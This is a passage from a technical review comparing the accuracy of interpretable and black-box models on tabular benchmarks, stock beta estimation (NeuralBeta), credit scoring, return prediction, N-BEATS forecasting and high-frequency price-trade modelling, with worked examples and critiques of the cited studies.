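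In regression, the models ranked clearly. EBM came first, followed by IGANN, linear regression with polynomial terms, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. Plain linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour averaging came last. In classification, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other models' results overlapped too much to rank them.

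One possible explanation is that classification accuracy ignores many errors in the estimated probabilities. A model that estimates a probability of 0.6 when the truth is 0.9 still picks the right class, whereas in regression every deviation counts as error. This can't be the full explanation, because the ranking stayed unclear when the researchers scored the probabilities themselves. They suggest that classes often overlap, so results depend on details of each dataset that general measures of size or complexity don't capture.

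They tested this by training a random forest to predict, from such measures, how far one method would beat another. It had some success in regression and almost none in classification. An analyst can therefore partly predict whether a restrictive formula will hurt a regression model, but for a classifier the only reliable way to find out is to try both kinds of model.

The contrast between classification and regression is especially large for TabArena's plain linear models. After tuning and ensembling, they had a rating of 1,070 in classification, above the default random forest, but only 435 in regression, near the bottom of the list.

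Symbolic regression did very well on small samples, but it did worse relative to the other methods as the number of rows grew. Longer searches didn't help. The formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, which the researchers attribute to the rule that selects the final formula, because it penalises length heavily. This fits the prediction that a fixed restriction reduces accuracy more on large datasets.

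Interactions are harder to study on real tables because nobody knows the true function. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore also used artificial data in which the features that determine the class differ from case to case. On three such tasks, EBM's accuracy was 63.6, 65.3 and 69.0 per cent, and TICL³'s was 66.3, 67.5 and 78.7 per cent. The gap of almost ten points on the third task is far larger than any difference between the two models' averages on collections of real datasets. This kind of dependence is evidently uncommon or weak in most public datasets, although it may be common in a particular application.

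Tuning can also create apparent differences. The paper that introduced IGANN reported that the model could outperform EBM, one of the best interpretable models, especially on small tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* often found the reverse, and attributed the discrepancy to the earlier experiments, which had weakened EBM by setting its number of interactions to zero.

More expressive methods such as EBM, IGANN and polynomial regression needed ten to a hundred times as much computation as the simplest models. IGANN was the slowest method apart from symbolic regression, which used all the time it was allowed. Every job ran on one processor core without a graphics card, which put IGANN at a disadvantage because it is based on neural networks.

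### When the test data differ from the training data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also repeated its comparison with a deliberate mismatch between training and test data. For regression, the researchers sorted the cases by target value and held out one quarter for testing. A model of house prices, for example, might have to predict the prices of the most expensive quarter of houses after training only on cheaper ones. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two.

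EBM, IGANN and symbolic regression remained the best regression methods. Polynomial regression and decision trees became less competitive, while linear models with a sparsity penalty were relatively robust. This is to be expected because a polynomial can rise or fall steeply outside the range of the training data, and a decision tree predicts averages of training targets, so it cannot predict a price above the highest one in its training set.

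Dimitriadis and colleagues made the missing comparison with a black box, testing their additive model against LightGBM on versions of the TALENT datasets in which the test cases follow a different distribution. They report that additive structure has a previously unrecognised benefit under these conditions. Lin and colleagues' reasoning about unstable nonlinear patterns would also apply to interactions. However, LightGBM was the only black box tested, and an artificial split may not resemble the changes that occur after a model is deployed.

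### The distance to the newest models

The largest gaps in the October 2026 rankings are between foundation models and all older models. Kumo-Tabular led with a rating of 1,957, just ahead of LimiX-2 at 1,948. According to the ratings in Cheng and colleagues, EBM should beat LimiX-2 on fewer than one dataset in fifty.

Little of the 694-point gap between EBM and LimiX-2 is due to interpretability. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model like EBM but with no readable formula, is also 538 points below LimiX-2. Less than a quarter of the gap therefore separates the additive EBM from LightGBM, and the rest separates boosted trees from pretrained networks. The average gaps to the best method follow a similar pattern, at 20.6 per cent for EBM, 17.1 for LightGBM and 3.3 for LimiX-2.

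For someone choosing a model, though, the full accuracy gap between an interpretable model and the best available one matters. In 2024, LightGBM was close to the most accurate option for tabular data, and a user who chose an EBM instead usually lost little accuracy. By late 2026 the alternative was a foundation model, and the same EBM was much further behind. TICL³ and KernelICL reduce that loss because they get their accuracy from a pretrained network.

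## Estimating stock betas with a regression formula inside the network

On tabular data, built-in formulas usually reduce accuracy slightly or not at all, but one may have improved it in NeuralBeta, which Liu and colleagues developed at the financial data company Bloomberg. In most of their tests, a network with a regression inside it hedged stocks slightly better than the same kind of network without one, and in one test it did much better.

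### Beta and the hedging error

If a stock's beta, its sensitivity to the market, is 1.5 and the market falls by 2 per cent, the stock falls by 3 per cent on average. An investor who owns $1,000 of the stock can cancel the market's effect by betting $1,500 against a market index. Suppose the market falls by 2 per cent and the stock by 3.5 per cent. The investor loses $35 on the stock and gains $30 on the index, which leaves a loss of 0.5 per cent of the holding. This remainder is the hedging error,

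e = y − βx,

where y is the stock's return and x is the market's.

Welch (2022), in *Simply Better Market Betas*, shows why a hedge equal to beta minimizes variance. If the investor bets w dollars against the market for every dollar of stock, the variance of the combined return, divided by the market's variance, is a constant plus w² − 2wβ, which is lowest at w = β.

The investor needs the beta of the days to come, but betas drift and nobody can observe them. The usual estimate comes from a rolling regression. It takes the most recent days, perhaps a year of them, and finds the beta that would have minimised the squared hedging errors. With one factor and no intercept, that is

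β = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

The window moves forward one day at a time. Estimates are noisy if the window is short and stale if it is long. Every day inside the window counts equally, while the day just before it is ignored. Weighted least squares makes this cutoff less abrupt by giving each day a weight wᵢ, so that β = Σwᵢxᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢxᵢ². Analysts often let the weights decay exponentially with age, and Welch suggests a half-life of about 90 trading days.

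### The regression layer

NeuralBeta replaces this fixed method with a network that estimates the next day's beta from up to 256 days of returns. Liu and colleagues trained a single network on all stocks to minimise the next day's squared hedging error. For the network's main body, they tried a GRU, which reads the days in order and updates a running summary, and an attention network, which compares the days with one another directly.

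The unrestricted version outputs beta itself. The interpretable version outputs a positive weight for each past day and passes the weights through a regularised weighted regression:

β̂ = (V⁻¹ + XᵀWX)⁻¹ (V⁻¹μ + XᵀWy).

Each row of X holds one day's factor returns, y lists the stock's returns, and W has the daily weights on its diagonal. The other two symbols, μ and V, are the mean and variance of a prior, a starting belief about beta. The estimate moves toward μ when the data carry little weight, and V determines how strongly. Training sets a single μ and V for all stocks and days.

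Take two days with market returns x = (1, 2) and stock returns y = (1, 4), a prior mean of 1 and a prior variance of 1. If both days have the same weight w, the formula becomes

β̂ = (1 + 9w) / (1 + 5w).

| Weight on each day | Calculation | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 / 1.5 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 10 / 6 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 91 / 51 | 1.78 |
| Ordinary least squares | 9 / 5 | 1.80 |

Small weights keep the estimate near the prior mean, and large weights bring it close to ordinary least squares. The network therefore controls how much the whole window influences the estimate, as well as which days within it count most.

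The unrestricted version is less of a black box than its name implies, because both versions predict the stock's return as beta times the factor return. Unlike IMN, whose coefficients depend on the same inputs that they multiply, NeuralBeta must set its coefficient before the next day's market return is known. Neither version can therefore represent a stock that falls harder in a falling market than it climbs in a rising one. A hedger has to accept that limit, since the hedge must be in place beforehand. But because both versions share it, the experiments measure only how the regression layer affects accuracy, not how predicting through a beta does.

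### What the layer rules out

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layer reduces the network's expressivity. With one factor, the reduction is easy to derive. Because wᵢxᵢyᵢ equals wᵢxᵢ² times the ratio yᵢ/xᵢ, the formula is the same as

β̂ = [ μ/V + Σwᵢxᵢ²·(yᵢ/xᵢ) ] / [ 1/V + Σwᵢxᵢ² ].

This is a weighted average, with positive weights, of the prior mean and the daily ratios of stock return to market return, leaving out days when the market didn't move. Beta must therefore lie between the smallest and largest of these values. In the example, the prior mean is 1 and the ratios are 1 and 2, so no choice of weights can produce a beta of 0.5 or 2.5, though the unrestricted network could output either.

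On real returns these bounds are very loose. If the market rises by 0.01 per cent on a quiet day and the stock rises by 1 per cent, the ratio is 100, and a window of 256 days will usually contain some such day. Welch's estimator narrows the range by clipping each daily stock return to between −2 and +4 times the market's return before running the regression. If NeuralBeta's layer were given data clipped this way and the prior mean was between −2 and 4, every beta it produced would also be in that range.

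A more practical limit is that the layer averages past relationships and can't extrapolate from them. Suppose beta has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 over three days with no noise. The obvious forecast is 0.8, but if the prior mean is below 0.6, the formula can't predict more than 0.6. An unrestricted network could learn to continue the trend.

### Accuracy on artificial and real returns

Liu and colleagues began with artificial data, for which they knew the true beta. For each of three tasks, they generated 100,000 series of 65 days and kept a tenth for testing. Beta stayed constant in the first task, jumped once at a random point in the second, and followed a sine wave in the third.

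The market tests used daily returns of 468 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Data from 2010 to 2017 were used for training, 2018 and 2019 for choosing settings, and 2020 to 2023 for testing. One test used the market as the only factor, and the other added two indices that track the returns associated with company size and with cheap "value" stocks. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced RMSE relative to ordinary least squares, so a negative number means a larger error.

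| Task | Exponential weights | GRU, unrestricted | GRU, interpretable | Attention, unrestricted | Attention, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant beta | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| One jump | 20.21 | 21.80 | 21.98 | 21.65 | 22.22 |
| Cyclical beta | 17.84 | 22.54 | 21.95 | 21.10 | 20.84 |
| Real stocks, one factor | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Real stocks, three factors | 0.34 | −2.02 | 0.84 | −4.49 | 0.95 |

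The interpretable version did better in eight of the ten direct comparisons. The two exceptions were the comparisons on cyclical betas, where it did worse by 0.59 points with the GRU and 0.26 with attention. A formula that can't extrapolate should do worst on cyclical betas, because they keep changing after the window ends.

Liu and colleagues write that NeuralBeta "significantly outperforms" both regression methods in all three artificial tasks, but the paper's table shows that when beta was constant, three of the four NeuralBeta variants did slightly worse than least squares and the fourth did 0.01 per cent better.

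Almost no improvement was possible on that task. With 64 days of data, errors in a constant beta add only about 1/64 to the squared hedging error, and the best possible estimator removes about an eightieth of that. This lowers the RMSE by roughly 0.01 per cent, which is what the interpretable attention network achieved. Its regression layer can compute the best estimator exactly. Liu and colleagues drew the betas from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 and gave the noise a variance of 1, so the correct settings are μ = 1, V = 1 and a weight of 1 on every day. The unrestricted network had to approximate the same calculation and fell 0.14 points short.

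### Why three factors made the difference

The largest effect in the table comes from the three-factor test. Both networks hedged worse than least squares without the regression layer (by 2.02 and 4.49 per cent) and better with it (by 0.84 and 0.95 per cent).

The unrestricted networks probably didn't fail because they lacked capacity. Liu and colleagues say the general framework includes the ordinary regression formulas as special cases, so a sufficiently large and well-trained network should at least have matched them. But a regression on three factors is harder to learn than a regression on one. With one factor, beta is one sum divided by another, but with three, the network must in effect learn from noisy returns how to invert a 3 × 3 matrix to separate factors that move together. The regression layer does the inversion exactly, so the network only has to learn the weights.

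The restriction therefore probably helped by making the network easier to train, but that isn't clearly a benefit of interpretability itself. A designer could give a black box the same starting point by having it output a correction to the least-squares beta. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a network, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of a readable formula from the benefit of starting with a good estimate.

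With one factor, the two versions differ by 0.04 and 0.09 points, too little to establish that the formula helps. The table has no error bars, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The test period contains hundreds of thousands of daily stock returns, but they are far from independent because all 468 stocks share the same thousand or so market days. Squared errors also give extra weight to turbulent weeks such as those of March 2020. On the validation data from 2018 and 2019, the two attention networks ranked in the opposite order, with the unrestricted one slightly ahead.

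Liu and colleagues conclude that the interpretable design improves performance as well as transparency. Their figures for three factors support this, at least against the black boxes they trained, but those for one factor support only the conclusion that the layer did not visibly hurt performance.

### How large the real gains are

No method in the one-factor test had an error more than 0.40 per cent lower than that of least squares. One reason is that most of a stock's daily movement is unrelated to the market, so no beta can hedge it. Chan and Chu (2026), in *Objective Diversification of Dynamic Hedging*, found that rolling regressions removed only about 30 per cent of the squared daily returns of large US companies between 2022 and 2024.

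Much larger improvements in beta can therefore look tiny when measured by hedging error. In *Estimating Stock Market Betas via Machine Learning*, Drobetz, Hollstein and colleagues (2024) used both measures to score the same beta forecasts, made for US stocks from 1979 onwards. Their machine-learning models used 81 predictors, including company accounts and trading volume, whereas NeuralBeta uses only returns. The table shows squared errors over the following year, multiplied by 100.

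| Method | Error in the hedged return | Error in beta |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, one year of daily returns | 7.62 | 9.70 |
| Exponential weights, long half-life | 7.61 | 9.44 |
| Vasicek shrinkage | 7.56 | 8.91 |
| Welch's clipped returns | 7.55 | 8.77 |
| Linear regression on 81 predictors | 7.54 | 9.15 |
| Neural network | 7.48 | 7.79 |
| Random forest | 7.47 | 7.77 |

The neural network cut the error in beta by 20 per cent compared with least squares, but the hedging error by only 2 per cent. A plain linear regression with the same 81 predictors had a 17 per cent larger squared error in beta than the neural network, though its squared hedging error was less than 1 per cent larger.

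Vasicek shrinkage, a method from 1973, is the most revealing comparison for NeuralBeta. It pulls each stock's least-squares beta b towards the average beta of all stocks, b̄:

β = k·b + (1 − k)·b̄, where k = σ_b² / (σ_b² + s²).

Here σ_b² is the variance of betas across stocks and s² is the squared standard error of this stock's estimate. NeuralBeta's layer does the same calculation if every day has equal weight, except that it treats the intercept differently. In the worked example with weights of 1, b is 1.8, the prior mean is 1 and s² is 1/5, so k = 1/1.2 and β is again 1.67.

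In the data of Drobetz and colleagues, this simple adjustment reduced the squared hedging error by 0.8 per cent. NeuralBeta's best one-factor result reduced RMSE by 0.40 per cent, which is also a reduction of about 0.8 per cent in squared error. The two studies cover different stocks, periods and horizons, so the match may be a coincidence, but it raises the possibility that much of NeuralBeta's gain comes from the prior and little from the learned daily weights. Running the layer with equal weights would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues compared it only with ordinary and exponentially weighted regression.

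Welch's clipped returns are another strong baseline missing from their experiments. *Simply Better Market Betas around the Globe* (Chung, 2024) compared 11 estimators in 53 stock markets, and the version of Welch's method that also discounts old data hedged best in 42 of them. The length of the least-squares window also matters. In Chan and Chu's data, extending it from 60 to 180 days raised the share of squared returns removed from 30.06 to 30.56 per cent. Liu and colleagues tuned the half-life of the exponential weights but do not mention tuning the least-squares window. A weak baseline would inflate the gains of both versions of NeuralBeta equally, so it would not affect the comparison between them.

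The choice of stocks has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues used companies that were in the S&P 500 on 1 May 2024 and had prices going back to the start of 2010, so their sample leaves out companies that failed or shrank in the meantime. They reasoned that this omission matters for testing investment strategies but not for comparing estimators. However, Drobetz and colleagues, whose sample includes companies that later disappeared, found that machine learning helped most with small stocks, rarely traded stocks and stocks that had recently lost value. Liu's sample contains few of these, so the gains could differ on a complete sample.

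Later research supports using neural networks to estimate betas more than it supports the regression layer. In *Conditional Betas* (2025), a neural network predicted better out of sample than regression-based estimators did. In *Beta Estimation Under Infrequent Trading*, Mendoza and Onishchenko (2026) found that neural networks were the best of several machine-learning methods in a market where shares trade infrequently, and were up to 43 per cent more precise than the model practitioners usually use. Neither study compared an interpretable network with an unrestricted one.

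Chan and Chu, who cite NeuralBeta, instead sought an interpretable estimate by averaging five rolling betas, each designed to minimise a different measure of risk. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to choose the weights. Their squared hedging error was 0.08 to 0.27 per cent lower than that of least squares, depending on the window, but they too give no confidence intervals. They did not rerun NeuralBeta, so its three-factor result still rests on the original experiment.

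### Reading the daily weights

The weights sometimes show clearly what the network has learned. When Liu and colleagues used an artificial beta that jumped from 2 to 0, the average weights were close to zero before the jump and rose sharply after it. For real stocks in October 2020, the network learned weights that grew exponentially towards the present over the second half of the window, a scheme that analysts often choose by hand.

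In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the most recent days had unusually low weights. Liu and colleagues think the network discounted them because extreme volatility made them unreliable. But a day's influence on beta is proportional to wᵢxᵢ², so a day on which the market moves by 5 per cent has 25 times the influence of a 1 per cent day with the same weight. The volatile days could therefore have dominated the estimate despite their low weights.

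Different weights can also produce the same beta, just as different coefficients can produce the same prediction in a locally linear network. In the two-day example, weights of 0.2 and 0.3 give a beta of 1.5, and so do weights of 3 and 1, although the second day appears more important under 0.2 and 0.3 and the first day under 3 and 1.

The network doesn't show why its weights are high or low, so Liu and colleagues plotted the weights alongside volatility for 2020 and linked low weights to volatility. They worked out that explanation after training, as they would have had to with a black box.

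## Credit scoring, return prediction and forecasting

NeuralBeta's clear gain with three factors is unusual in finance. In credit scoring and general forecasting, interpretable networks have mostly tied with unrestricted ones. Interpretable models did clearly worse in a study of boosted trees on 458,913 card customers. The other clear gain comes from high-frequency trading data, where a 12-parameter formula forecast better than the network researchers had used to find it.

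### The FICO contest

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build an explainable model of loan default. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features, and asked them to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Rudin and her colleagues entered with *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), where they argue that most algorithms perform almost equally on data of this kind. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) later gave the full comparison.

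Their two-layer additive risk model sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. In the first layer, each group has a small scorecard that produces its own probability of default, r_k. The second layer combines the ten probabilities:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The scorecards add points in steps. An applicant whose "external risk estimate" is below 81 gets 0.768 points, plus another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. The points for these steps cannot be negative, so a worse estimate can never reduce the predicted risk.

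An ordinary two-layer network has the same form, except that each input feeds every hidden unit instead of just one and the weights can have any sign. This makes the contest close to a same-family comparison. Chen and colleagues ran the competing models twice, once on the original features and once on the step features:

| Model | Accuracy, steps | AUROC, steps | Accuracy, original | AUROC, original |
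|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 0.806 | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.732 | 0.800 | 0.709 | 0.782 |
| Two-layer network | 0.731 | 0.800 | 0.684 | 0.750 |
| Eight-layer network | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.674 | 0.750 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 | 0.699 | 0.771 |

The additive model was 0.007 more accurate than the two-layer network, while scores varied by about 0.02 between the ten test folds. The step features raised the network's accuracy by much more, 0.047. Once the black boxes had these features, they gained nothing from being able to combine them, and even logistic regression was as accurate. This dataset evidently contains few interactions worth learning, as one would expect from Rudin's argument about structured data.

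A preprocessing effect that large makes it risky to compare models that receive different inputs. Yang, Zheng and E (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Networks for Panel Data Analysis in Economics*, predicted whether people in a Chinese city had a job from their monthly insurance payments. Their interpretable network was right 94.5 per cent of the time, against 92.9 per cent for the best conventional model. But their network learned its own features from the raw payments, while the other models, including ordinary neural networks, received handcrafted summaries. That difference in inputs may explain the lead.

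*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a much simpler entry in the FICO contest, with only two rules of three conditions each. It was less accurate than the best models, at 72 per cent compared with about 74 per cent. It won first place in a test where data scientists saw the explanations and had to predict the model's output, with 70 per cent of the marks for accurate predictions and 30 per cent for speed.

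Lenders also need to rank applicants, and a yes/no rule only sorts them into two groups. Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.621 for the algorithm behind this entry. That figure looks too low, because the AUROC of a yes/no rule is the average of its accuracy on defaulters and its accuracy on non-defaulters. About half of these applicants defaulted, so the AUROC should be close to the overall accuracy, which Chen and colleagues reported as 0.711. An AUROC of 0.711 would still be almost 0.1 below the additive model's.

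### Monotone networks and larger credit datasets

A lender usually wants a model to be monotone, so that more late payments never improve a score. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) compares an unrestricted network with a neural additive model and a monotone version that groups some related features. The table shows the AUC in per cent.

| Dataset | Unrestricted | Additive | Monotone, grouped |
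|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| COMPAS | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Heart failure | 87.0 | 89.8 | 90.6 |

The restrictions made almost no difference on the credit and reoffending data. The largest gain was on the heart data, which cover only 299 patients. Restrictions should help most on small samples, but scores from so few patients are also unreliable.

The grouping was necessary because additive curves can reward applicants for paying later. In a monotone but purely additive version, an applicant with one payment 30–59 days late, one 60–89 days late and one over 90 days late had 3.9 risk points. If the first payment had also been 60–89 days late, the total would have fallen to 3.4. A joint function of the three late-payment counts removed the problem, but it is harder to read than three separate curves.

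Two other credit studies found that interpretable models performed about as well as black boxes. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), a logistic regression on daily account histories had an AUC of 0.8996, against 0.8940 for XGBoost. The study treats the two as equal in performance. With month-end data, the regression's AUC was 0.8920, so its small lead depended on the daily data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that an interpretable model using a few of the features in the Lending Club loan data performed comparably to a black box using all of them.

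Plain regression is sometimes less accurate than more flexible models. In *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (2026), error rates for loans at least 90 days late fell as the models became more flexible, and a deep network did best overall. The study's interpretable models were ordinal, multinomial and penalised regressions, so the result doesn't show how an additive network with curved effects would have done.

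The clearest drop in performance comes from American Express data on 458,913 customers. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) trained boosted trees under increasingly strict rules. The score was the average of a ranking measure and the share of defaults among the riskiest 4 per cent of customers. An unrestricted model with 188 columns scored 0.783. Keeping only the 87 columns with a clear direction of risk, and forcing the model's predictions to follow all of those directions, lowered the score by about 0.014. Allowing only 15 summary scores as inputs lowered it by about 0.090.

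Both drops in performance are partly due to the information lost with the discarded columns, so they overstate the effect of monotonicity alone. When one input was raised, the unrestricted model's output moved against the expected direction in 9 to 15 per cent of tests. A lender that forbids such violations can't use this model, however accurate it is.

Tan also used a monotone recurrent network to compress customers' payment histories into three features. Adding these to the 15 summaries recovered about 5 per cent of the lost score, but adding them to the unrestricted model did not significantly improve it. In a companion paper, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), this kind of network had an AUC less than 0.0017 below that of unrestricted sequence networks. Those tests used artificial data in which risk was monotone, so the restriction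 excluded nothing useful.

Sample size may not explain the larger losses. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* found no association in recent years between sample size and which kind of model had the higher AUC, based on the 37 papers that reported AUC.

### Predicting returns with thousands of features

Models of stock returns rarely explain more than 5 per cent of the variance, as Laguerre (2026) notes in *Is sophistication a panacea?*. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that large models are a better choice than small ones even with so little signal.

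They predicted the US stock market's monthly return from 15 indicators, using only the previous 12 months of data. They expanded the indicators into up to 12,000 features by taking sines and cosines of random weighted sums, then fitted the coefficients by ridge regression with penalty strength z.

They argue that more features reduce approximation error, while the penalty controls estimation error. With little or no penalty, test error peaks when the number of features equals the number of observations, because only one set of coefficients then fits the training data exactly. With more features, many sets fit, and the regression uses the one with the smallest coefficients, so test error falls again. In their data, the average return of a market-timing strategy rose with the number of features. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), the empirical benefit disappears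 above about 50 features per observation, or 600 features for 12 months.

Nagel (2025) offered a simpler explanation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. When features vastly outnumber observations, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the 12 training returns, with more weight on months whose indicators resemble today's. Economic indicators move slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent, and the strategy mostly follows recent returns. It also takes smaller positions when the indicators are volatile, because past months then look less like the present.

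On this view, the model followed recent returns because of its design, not because it had learned that they predict future ones, and this happened to be profitable historically. Nagel tested the explanation on artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. The method still built a strategy that followed recent returns, and the strategy performed badly.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, traced the model's success to the historical average return. Kelly and colleagues had fitted their model without an intercept and without centring the features, so the features could stand in for the intercept and pick up the average return. Once Guo and colleagues centred the features, the forecasting power disappeared. Models with the real indicators also did not significantly outperform models with randomly resampled ones.

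They also objected to counting features as a measure of complexity. A better measure is the effective degrees of freedom,

1 + Σ d_j²/(d_j² + z),

where the d_j² measure how much the features vary in each independent direction. With a penalty of z = 10⁹, a model with 1,000 features has about one effective degree of freedom and predicts little more than the average. An unpenalised regression with 15 features has 16. By this measure, the "complex" model is the simpler of the two.

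Laguerre's results are more favorable to large models. They describe when ridge regression on random features beats a forecast of zero. If the model's assumptions allow it to learn anything useful, a large enough penalty always makes it beat that forecast, and a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. If the relationship between indicators and returns changes after training, the signal has to be stronger. In an application to the US market, portfolios based on this method were worth substantially more to an investor than a strategy that bet on short-term reversals.

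The dispute bears on whether interpretable networks perform worse, although neither side compared one with a matching black box. If Nagel or Guo and colleagues are right, a rule that fits in one sentence could replace thousands of features with little loss of performance. If Kelly and colleagues are right, a large model with a strong penalty can be safe in noisy data without being readable.

### Factor formulas

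Conditional autoencoders restrict return prediction in a different way. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *Autoencoder Asset Pricing Models*, required the return of stock i in month t to follow

r_{i,t} = β(z_{i,t−1})·f_t + error.

A neural network turns a company's characteristics z, such as its size and recent returns, into a few sensitivities β to factors f_t. The factors are common to all stocks, and the model learns them from returns. The model has no separate intercept for each stock, so a high expected return has to come from exposure to the factors. A person can read a stock's sensitivities, but the network that computes them is opaque, as in IMN.

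The model's pricing errors on new data were far smaller than those of other leading factor models. But those models also use factor formulas, most with simpler sensitivities, so the result is evidence for flexible sensitivities within a factor formula. To measure the formula's own effect on accuracy, researchers would have to compare the model with a network that has the same input characteristics and training but can predict each return directly.

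*An Interpretable Neural Network for Parameter Inference* (Pfitzinger, 2021) made the strength of such a restriction depend on the data. In this locally linear network, a prior pulls each case's coefficients towards their overall averages. If the data don't support variation between cases, the model reduces to an ordinary regression. This protects against fitting noise without ruling out nonlinear effects in advance.

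### Trend and seasonal curves in N-BEATS

General forecasting offers a closer same-family comparison. N-BEATS, which Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a stack of small networks called blocks. Each block reads the recent history and produces part of the forecast and a reconstruction of that history. The next block receives what the reconstruction missed, and the final forecast is the sum of these parts.

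In the generic version, the blocks learn whatever forecast shapes reduce error. In the interpretable version, the first group of blocks can output only a trend, in the form of a low-degree polynomial such as θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t². The second group can output only a seasonal pattern, in the form of a sum of sines and cosines. A user can plot the two curves separately.

The main test was M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 time series from finance, industry, demography and other fields. The first measure below, sMAPE, is a percentage error. The second, OWA, compares errors with those of a simple seasonally adjusted forecast, which scores 1. Lower is better for both.

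| Model | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| M4 winner | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 11.168 | 0.797 |
| N-BEATS, interpretable | 11.174 | 0.798 |
| Both versions combined | 11.135 | 0.795 |

The interpretable version was only 0.006 percentage points worse than the generic one. Both were ensembles of 180 networks, so averaging didn't favour either, although the generic version had many more blocks. Tan points out that the winner of the competition also had a classical formula inside it, because it combined a recurrent network with exponential smoothing. On a separate collection of tourism series, the interpretable version had a slightly higher error, 18.97 per cent against the generic version's 18.47.

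The near-tie is less surprising given that the formula can produce any forecast, just as IMN's weighted sum can produce any prediction. For an 18-month forecast, the seasonal part has 17 independent waves, which together with a straight line can reproduce any 18 numbers exactly. The "seasonal" curve can therefore contain patterns that have nothing to do with seasons.

Later work has mostly introduced new competitors rather than overturned this result. Olivares, Challu and colleagues (2021) added outside variables to N-BEATS and reduced errors in electricity price forecasts by nearly 20 per cent, while keeping an interpretable version. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), one-layer linear models beat several much larger Transformer networks on nine datasets. Since then, companies have released pretrained forecasting models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's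 Chronos, which can forecast a new series without further training. These models don't build their forecasts from trend and seasonal curves, so an interpretable model that matches the generic N-BEATS may no longer match the best black box.

### A compact formula for prices and trades

Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, used a black box to find a readable model. They aimed to predict the next price change and the next signed volume, which is positive when a buyer starts the trade and negative when a seller does. Their data covered trades in ten US stocks in June 2024, and they trained on the first half and tested on the second.

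They first trained a network with three hidden layers on the previous 20 trades. SHAP values showed that the latest trade mattered most. From the shapes of its effects, they wrote down a formula for the next return:

r_t = α + A·tanh(βv) + sign(v)·[C − D·tanh(λ|r|)] + error,

where v and r are the volume and return of the latest trade. The first tanh term means that a purchase tends to push the price up, but that a very large purchase has little more effect than a large one. The bracket makes the forecast depend on whether the price has already moved. If it hasn't, the model expects the pressure to continue. If it has moved far enough, the bracket turns negative and works against the latest trade.

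A second equation of the same form predicts volume, so the model has 12 parameters. The network has 8,930, calculated from its layer sizes. The table gives the R² on the test data, averaged over the ten stocks.

| Model | Trades used | R², returns | R², volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Network | 20 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Compact formula | 1 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| Compact formula, extended | 20 | 0.085 | 0.099 |

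The one-trade formula predicted returns better than the network for seven of the ten stocks. For the other three, Intel, Apple and Tesla, its R² was 88 to 91 per cent of the network's. The extended version, which gives older trades less weight, predicted volume better than the network for every stock.

The network should be able to approximate this formula closely, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain its lower scores. It probably fitted noise as well as signal. It was also a weak baseline, since Naviglio and Lillo used the same design for every stock, and the linear model beat it on returns for one stock and on volume for three. A smaller or more heavily penalised network might have matched the formula. They also tested the formula on the same ten stocks they had used to work out its form, and within the same month.

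### How far noise explains these results

A short calculation shows why restrictions could help when the signal is weak. Suppose that a share s of the variance in returns is predictable, and that a regression estimates p coefficients from n observations. Estimating them adds an error of roughly (1 − s)p/n of the variance. The regression therefore beats a constant forecast only if

n > p(1 − s)/s.

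When half the variance is predictable, a regression with 20 coefficients needs roughly 20 observations to predict as well as no model. When only 1 per cent is predictable, it needs 1,980, or 165 years of monthly returns. A formula with two coefficients that captures only half of that weak signal needs about 400 months, or 33 years. With 50 years of data, the smaller model would predict slightly better than no model, while the larger one would predict worse, even though it can capture more of the signal.

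This could account for the results of Naviglio and Lillo, and for some of NeuralBeta's gain. But it would be a poor explanation if a well-chosen penalty gave a black box the same benefit. The work on random features suggests that a penalty can provide much of that benefit, and neither NeuralBeta nor the price–trade formula has been compared with a black box designed to test this.

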